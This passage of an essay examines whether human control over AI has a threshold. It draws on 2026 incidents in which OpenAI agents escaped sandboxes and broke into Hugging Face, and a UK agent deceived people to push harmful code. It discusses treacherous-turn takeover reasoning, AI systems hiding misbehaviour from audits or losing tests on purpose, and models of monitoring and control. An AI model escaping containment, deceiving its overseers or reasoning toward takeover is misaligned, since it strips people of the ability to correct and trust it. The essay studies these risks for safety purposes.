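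OpenAI also got faster at responding. It took eight weeks to understand what its agents were doing in the spring, but noticed the model that got out in September in 15 minutes. Developers can also combine a box with other safeguards. When OpenAI repeated the hacking test with the instructions and software that surround its public ChatGPT models, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases.

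The opposing view is that each fix will have to contain a stronger system than the one that prompted it. An OpenAI employee told Booth anonymously that models had broken out of sandboxes before and that the company always tried to patch them, but that nobody can patch "every single thing that a creative AI can do." Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research asked what people should expect from much more powerful models if this one could not be contained. Peter Wildeford of the nonprofit AI Policy Network supports stronger containment but thinks people should prepare for even the best practices to fall short.

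The events of early July support them more strongly than they may have intended. OpenAI repaired its software service and resumed testing on July 7, and agents were back on the internet on July 8. The repair failed within about a day against agents much like those that had made it necessary, rather than a stronger generation of models, partly because the people who made it did not yet understand what they were repairing. The September leak came after another round of hardening. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists further weaknesses found by the company's own red-teaming agents, including escapes from hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet.

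Those last findings can support either side. It is much better for a supervised agent to find a hole than for a model in training to find it, and OpenAI resumed training only with stronger defenses. But red-teaming can test a box only against existing models. When a new model is clearly stronger than its predecessors, the developer will learn whether the box holds it by putting it inside.

If the strongest models of 2027 and 2028 search the same offline environment for as long as those of 2026 did and find fewer ways out, that would be evidence that repairs are improving faster than the models' ability to escape. If they find as many, developers would have to rely more on the other measure OpenAI mentions, slowing the growth of capabilities until the safeguards catch up. Physically disconnecting the network would remove many routes at once, but OpenAI's research box is meant to be temporary,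 so a model that never found a way out would still get access to the internet, staff messages and source code once it passed the review.

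## Whether there is a point at which human control ends

If a model misused its access to a company's source code today, the company could probably withdraw the access and repair most of the damage. The four views disagree about whether people will always be able to do that, and whether they would lose the ability gradually or at a threshold. People who talk about such a threshold may mean either of two quite different things.

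Some writers mean a threshold in capability. *Treacherous Turn*, a LessWrong reference entry, says that past a certain level of capability, an agent can resist its operators' attempts to shut it down or change its goals. If this is right, how much people have delegated hardly matters, because a capable enough system could take whatever they had kept.

Others mean a threshold in how much people rely on a system. If hospitals and power stations could not run for a week without it, people could lose control of it even if it were neither clever nor hostile. The off switch would still work, but using it would do more harm than leaving the system on. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) relay a similar distinction from Yoshua Bengio between active loss of control, in which an AI system undermines people's control over it, and passive loss of control, in which people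 stop exercising that control.

Alternatively, there may be no threshold. Human control would then shrink gradually as systems progress from spam filters to one that nobody can correct, and no step would matter much more than the others.

Capability and reliance probably also interact. A fairly weak system could be impossible to remove from a society that had forgotten how to manage without it, whereas a system would need to be far more capable to resist removal by well-prepared people. So even if there is a threshold, it is unlikely to be a single test score.

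### A vague boundary between clear cases

A controlled agent differs from an uncontrolled one even if nobody can draw the line between them, because steps that are each too small to matter can add up to a large difference. Letting an agent run one more command without approval never turns a controlled agent into an uncontrolled one, but it doesn't follow that no number of such steps can. The same inference would prove that nobody ever goes bald, since losing one hair never makes anyone bald.

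The lack of a sharp line between today's agents and a superintelligence that nobody can stop also doesn't mean that people have already lost control. OpenAI stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

A vague boundary is also different from an unknown one. A particular bridge would collapse under some exact load, but nobody knows what it is, so engineers post a weight limit well below their best estimate. Baldness, by contrast, doesn't begin at an exact number of hairs. If control fades gradually, any official limit will be partly a convention, like the legal age of adulthood. If control can collapse, a limit needs a safety margin, because a small mistake about where the collapse begins could be disastrous.

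### Why a system might turn suddenly

The best-known reason to expect a threshold in capability is the treacherous turn. In this scenario, a misaligned system stops cooperating once it has a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that any attempt to stop it would fail. Bostrom imagines years in which driverless cars crash less and military robots hit fewer bystanders as their software improves. People conclude that smarter machines are safer, which is true until a "pivot point" at which more intelligence starts to make a machine more dangerous.

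The change in behaviour could be abrupt even if the system's capability grew smoothly. Suppose a misaligned system values continued cooperation at 10, a successful takeover at 100 and a failed one at zero. It does better by attacking once its chance of success passes 10 percent. If that chance rose from 9 to 11 percent, the system would switch from full cooperation to attempting a takeover.

But that revolt would fail about nine times in ten. A system might therefore turn against people while they can still stop it, and they might learn from its failed attempt. The dangerous system in Bostrom's story instead waits until it is almost certain to win, because it expects its chances to improve.

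Some treacherous turns involve no patience or deceit. Bostrom imagines an AI whose final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first, the best it can do is give helpful answers and make money. Its goal never changes, but it later becomes clever enough to put electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain, which achieves that goal more reliably.

### What good behaviour is worth as evidence

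If a misaligned system would behave well until it could win, it is hard to see what testing it could show. In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, Danaher compares this idea of Bostrom's to an argument about God. Some philosophers see apparently pointless suffering, such as a deer dying unseen in a forest fire, as evidence that there is no good God. Sceptical theists reply that the suffering may serve a purpose beyond human understanding. Their critics answer that anyone who believed this would not know whether to rescue a child bleeding in the woods, since that suffering might serve a purpose too.

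Bostrom likewise argues that we can't infer what a system is like from how it seems, because one that seems benevolent in every test may have plans its testers can't see. Danaher thinks this leads to one of two conclusions. One is that the idea is absurd and needs revising. If systems can hide their abilities as well as their goals, IBM's quiz-playing Watson might already have been biding its time. Danaher compares this to David Hume's point that past sunrises don't prove the sun will rise tomorrow. Hume was right in a sense, but people sensibly set that doubt aside when they make plans.

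The other conclusion is that Bostrom is not worried enough. If nobody can tell how a superintelligence would reason, and such remote possibilities deserve to be taken seriously, people should shut down all AI research and hope that no existing system has already passed the threshold. Danaher does not choose between the two conclusions.

People do not have to accept either, because good behaviour can be useful evidence without being conclusive. Suppose that before any testing there is a 70 percent chance that a system is safe, a 20 percent chance that it is misaligned and would slip up in tests, and a 10 percent chance that it is misaligned and can imitate a safe system perfectly. Enough tests will expose a system that slips up. If the system passes them all, the chance that it is safe rises to 70/80, or 87.5 percent, and further tests of its behaviour cannot raise it.

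The treacherous turn limits how much good behaviour can prove, and the limit depends on how likely perfect imitation is. Perfect imitation was practically impossible for Watson, so Danaher's absurd conclusion doesn't follow, but it might be quite likely for a superintelligence. The trend is in the wrong direction, since models now often identify situations as possible tests. Proving more would take evidence that an imitator could not fake, perhaps from inspecting the system's internal workings. Bostrom doubts that even this would be enough, because a clever system might realize that people were watching its thoughts and adjust them.

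The AI researcher Ben Goertzel thinks that perfect imitators are unlikely to appear without warning. He argued in 2016 that a system with limited resources would find it much easier to learn human values than to fake them, because a web of lies soon becomes hard to maintain. An essay co-written by Armstrong develops this into the idea of a "sordid stumble", in which a system with bad values will reveal them before it is good enough at deception to hide them.

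The incidents of 2026 look more like stumbles than treacherous turns, because the agents did harmful things openly enough for people to find out. But a stumble helps only if developers fix the underlying fault. If they train away just the visible behaviour, they may produce a system that hides it better. Goertzel's argument also doesn't cover the case of the sponsor with the electrodes. That system never had to maintain a lie, because pleasing the sponsor was its actual goal.

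### Degrees of lost control

A threshold also depends on what counts as losing control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of loss of control, but only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the cost. They compare these scenarios on two measures. Severity is how many people an event affects, and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun, like stopping a row of dominoes partway. (Standing the fallen dominoes up again is a separate matter.)

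| Degree | What happens | Estimated cost | Concrete scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm, fairly easy to contain | Below $1.4 billion | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, hard but possible to contain | From $1.4 billion up to an existential catastrophe | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | Permanent harm of the greatest severity, such as human extinction | An existential catastrophe | 4 |

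The lower line comes from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national event if it cost at least $1 billion. Stix and colleagues adjusted that figure for inflation and put the top of their scale at about $550 trillion, so the costs of disasters in the middle category can differ by a factor of almost 400,000. They do not intend any of the boundaries to be exact.

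The break-in at Hugging Face was a deviation, because the known damage was far below $1.4 billion and OpenAI could stop the agents once it understood what they were doing. The UK incident, in which an agent invented people to vouch for its harmful code, was also a deviation, because the software's maintainer rejected the code.

These classifications are correct but not very reassuring, because they depend on the outcome. If the maintainer had accepted the code and thousands of companies had installed it, the same behaviour might have caused a bounded loss of control. Stix and colleagues do not count deviations as loss of control, but they accept that some may be early warnings of it.

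Their method is also weakest at measuring persistence, which matters most for a threshold. They use a single cost estimate for both severity and persistence, so their chart cannot distinguish a terrible but brief accident from a minor harm that nobody can stop. A society that had lost the ability to correct its AI systems but had not yet suffered for it would not appear on the chart. Stix and colleagues recognize this problem when they describe loss of control as a "creeping problem" that may be hard to date.

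They also describe a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough access and capability to cause a loss of control as soon as something goes wrong, whether through misalignment or an ordinary malfunction. On this account, people could cross the important threshold years before any disaster, by giving AI systems enough access. They might then stay safe for a long time, but only as long as nothing triggered one.

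### A race between two kinds of AI labour

*Dynamical models of AI governability* (2026), from the nonprofit AI research group EleutherAI, uses a mathematical model to examine whether people will keep control as AI systems do more of the work of building new AI. The model divides this work into cooperative labour, which helps people oversee the next generation of systems, and uncooperative labour, which makes that oversight harder. Systems that do one kind of labour tend to build successors that do the same kind.

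| Symbol | Meaning | Central assumption |
|---|---|---|
| A and H₀ | AI labour and human labour spent on building AI | A keeps growing and H₀ stays fixed |
| q_u and q_c | Uncooperative and cooperative shares of AI labour | 5% and 95% at the start |
| q_h | Human labour relative to AI labour, H₀/A | Halves each time AI labour doubles |
| k_cu and k_hu | Leakage: how much uncooperative AI results by accident from the work of cooperative AI and of people | Constant |
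| k_uu | How well uncooperative labour reproduces itself, relative to cooperative labour | 1, so neither has an advantage |
| b and s | Misbehaviour that people have documented but not fixed, and misbehaviour they have fixed | Fixes follow documentation at a constant rate |
| e | Evasion: whatever keeps misbehaviour hidden | Grows with deliberate concealment and with the complexity of AI systems |
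| γ | How quickly new systems replace old ones | 1.75, relative to the growth of AI labour |

The main equation is

q_u′ = γ(F_u/F − q_u),

where F is all new production and F_u is the uncooperative part of it. The uncooperative share of the workforce therefore moves towards the uncooperative share of what the workforce is now producing. That part is

F_u = (1 − O_fix)(k_cu q_c + k_hu q_h + k_uu q_u).

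The second bracket adds up accidental leakage from cooperative AI, leakage from people, and the deliberate or inherited reproduction of uncooperative labour. The first bracket removes what people have learned to fix. O_fix, the fixed share of all misbehaviour, is s/(b + s + e). If b is 20, s is 30 and e is 50, people have documented half of the misbehaviour and fixed 30 percent. If e then doubles while b and s stay the same, the fixed share drops to 20 percent.

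People and cooperative AI build monitoring systems, while uncooperative AI develops some of the ways to evade them. If monitoring falls behind, people also lose some of the AI help they need to catch up.

With EleutherAI's central estimates, the uncooperative share of labour eventually settles at about 25 percent, well above the 10 percent the group treats as high risk. AI labour overtakes human labour after about a year, but nothing special happens then. The uncooperative share passes 10 percent about 1.4 years later and then rises slowly for years. EleutherAI concludes that failure is usually smooth, with no single moment at which people hand over control. In the median failing run, uncooperative labour passes 20 percent when AI does ten times as much of this work as people do.

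The model nevertheless contains a threshold, which lies in its assumptions rather than at a point in time. According to *Can we build an early warning system for loss of control*, a companion essay by the model's creator, uncooperative labour takes over completely if it reproduces itself 3 or 4 percent better than in the central estimate. Two worlds could therefore look almost the same for years and have very different outcomes. About three times as much monitoring would keep uncooperative labour's share below 10 percent. Fixing known problems six times as fast would do the same, but even extremely fast fixing could not bring the share much below 8 percent, because people can fix only the problems they have found.

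The creator rightly puts little weight on these figures as predictions. The model assumes that all the misbehaviour developers now observe can reproduce itself, but almost none of it can at present. If only a tenth of it could, the uncooperative share would settle at about 1.5 percent. The model also assumes that people never change their policies, however alarming the evidence becomes. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that at least one developer sometimes does.

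EleutherAI also ran a version based on *AI 2027*, in which leakage jumps when Agent-4 appears. Control then fails abruptly, but observed misbehaviour clearly rises before it falls, because the new uncooperative systems need time to develop ways of hiding. If this is right, a sudden failure may be easier to notice than a gradual one. A system that perfected its concealment before it did anything else wrong would be an exception, though a good enough audit could catch it looking for ways to hide, which is also uncooperative behaviour.

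### Smooth growth with and without a sudden loss

A simpler example, with invented numbers, shows how growing reliance can create a threshold. A company's AI agents add 100 new faults a month to its software, and each month the staff fix a share of all the faults present. As the company relies on the agents for more of its work, that share falls steadily from 60 to 20 percent.

In one version, unfixed faults remain but don't spread. In the other, agents copy and build on faulty code, so every two unfixed faults produce one more each month. If staff fix a share c of N faults, the next month there will be 100 + (1 − c)N faults without spreading and 100 + 1.5(1 − c)N with it. The table shows where the number of faults settles.

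| Share fixed each month | Faults if they do not spread | Faults if they spread |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 167 | 250 |
| 50% | 200 | 400 |
| 40% | 250 | 1,000 |
| 30% | 333 | No limit |
| 20% | 500 | No limit |

The number of faults in the company's software always levels off if faults don't spread, although the software gets steadily worse as staff fix a smaller share of them. If faults do spread, the number no longer levels off once staff fix less than a third of them, because each fault then leaves behind more than one fault on average.

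The company can still recover for a while. Suppose the fixed share drops from 40 to 30 percent when there are 1,000 spreading faults, and that staff can fix at most 1,200 a month. Working at that rate will reduce the number of faults only if there are fewer than 3,400. After 12 months there are about 3,390, so the company can still just recover. After 13 months there are about 3,660, and it can't. Somebody watching the total in the thirteenth month would see only another rise of about 8 percent.

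If the faults do not spread, the company never reaches such a point. Only 100 new faults appear each month, so staff who can fix 1,200 will eventually clear any backlog.

The difference depends entirely on whether uncorrected problems create more problems. Human skills can decline in this way, since a company with fewer experienced accountants can train fewer new ones. Bad behaviour can also pass between AI systems, as it did among the agents at OpenAI that replied to one another's notes. But people still choose what goes into the next model, so for now AI misbehaviour is probably closer to the version in which problems don't spread. That could change as AI systems do more to build their successors.

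### Limits that people set in advance

Developers have tried to set limits without knowing where a real threshold lies. Many have published safety policies that name dangerous capabilities and require stronger safeguards once a model has them. Google DeepMind's policy, for example, covers abilities that a model could use to undermine human control.

It can be hard to tell whether a model has crossed such a line. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model needed the company's stricter "AI Safety Level 3" protections. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 protections* explains that the company applied them anyway because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the line. When the boundary is unknown, it is right to add protections once developers can no longer show that a model is safe without them.

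Setting a capability limit for loss of control is harder, because researchers disagree about which capabilities would be enough to cause it, and at what level. Stix and colleagues therefore recommend limiting where people use a system, what it can access and what it has permission to do, all of which people can decide directly. These limits address reliance as well as capability, but they would not contain a system that could get around them.

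On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

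The measure they suggest, which comes from Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, or how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better model that gives it a probability of one in five has a perplexity of 5. Perplexity is a single number that falls fairly smoothly as models improve, so laboratories could agree on a limit before anybody reached it.

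Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on it would also push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting text. This objection is serious because the agents that broke out of their sandboxes were dangerous for what they could do with tools. Perplexity also cannot measure reliance, so a laboratory could stay within the limit while giving its agents control of everything it owned.

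Dario Amodei's proposal does not require anyone to locate a threshold. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. He would combine the wait with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training, but he opposes a general pause. The wait is aimed at the most worrying part of EleutherAI's model, in which a system with an undetected fault helps produce its successor.

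The incidents of 2026 suggest that a delay of 60 to 90 days would be useful but sometimes too short. OpenAI needed eight weeks to work out what its agents had been doing, which a 60-day delay would just have covered. Anthropic found out in August that one of its models had broken into outside systems in January. A delay helps only if people spend it looking for problems. They might use it better if it ended when they had passed certain checks rather than on a fixed date.

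### Signs that a threshold is near

One sign would be that small problems take longer and longer to fix. Suppose 100 extra faults appear in the company's software. In the version where faults spread, half of the excess is gone after 1.4 months if staff fix 60 percent of faults each month, after 2.4 months if they fix 50 percent, and after 6.6 months if they fix 40 percent. If they fix less than a third, the excess never goes away. Without spreading, recovery also slows as staff fix fewer faults, but halving the excess still takes only about two months when they fix 30 percent. Developers could measure this by planting harmless, known faults in their systems and timing how long those faults and their descendants last.

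The amount of misbehaviour that people observe is a weaker guide. In EleutherAI's simulations, 35 percent of runs end well. That share rises to 60 percent if observed misbehaviour is no higher than today's when AI labour matches human labour, and falls to 29 percent if it is higher. But every run that ends well looks almost the same as one that ends badly, so a lack of observed misbehaviour can't show that people are safe.

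Testing old models again with new methods can show how much earlier audits missed. If each new audit finds more misbehaviour in the same frozen model, the earlier audits missed a lot, and today's audits of the newest models are probably missing a lot too. EleutherAI found this pattern in Anthropic's published reports. If new audits stopped finding more, that would suggest that nearly all of the misbehaviour had been found. EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?* recommends keeping old models and the tools used to test them so that researchers can repeat the audits.

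Such measurements are reliable only while most AI labour is cooperative. The companion essay describes green, orange and red zones. The orange zone is a buffer in which people still have good measurements and time to act. The essay does not guarantee that the instruments will work in the red zone, where uncooperative systems might be corrupting them. A warning that control is nearing a threshold therefore has to come early, and people have to respond while the danger still looks modest.

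Fixed warning levels are hard to apply. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose seven indicators, including deception, manipulation and self-preservation, and a scale from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (a basic failure of control). Behaviour that appears only in controlled tests belongs at level 1, while signs of level 4 include three or more indicators in a single case and deliberate concealment. The UK incident fits parts of both descriptions, because it happened during a test but the agent deceived and manipulated real people and tried to get unauthorized access. The levels can still be useful for reporting, as long as nobody relies on the number alone.

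Finding a threshold in capability requires a more direct test. Developers could put a model in charge of a sealed copy of a computer network, tell it to keep control, and see whether staff can shut it out. If staff won every trial against one generation of models but only half against the next, control would be close to failing for systems of that strength. A misaligned system might lose on purpose, as Bostrom warned, so victories by staff would be weaker evidence than defeats.

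A company could measure its reliance on AI by switching off all its AI agents for a few days each year and seeing how much essential work its staff can still do. It would have to switch off every model at once, since OpenAI got through its restrictions on Astra largely by using other models. If staff could restore essential services within a day one year, within a week the next and not at all the year after, the company would have passed a threshold of control, even if none of its AI systems had misbehaved.
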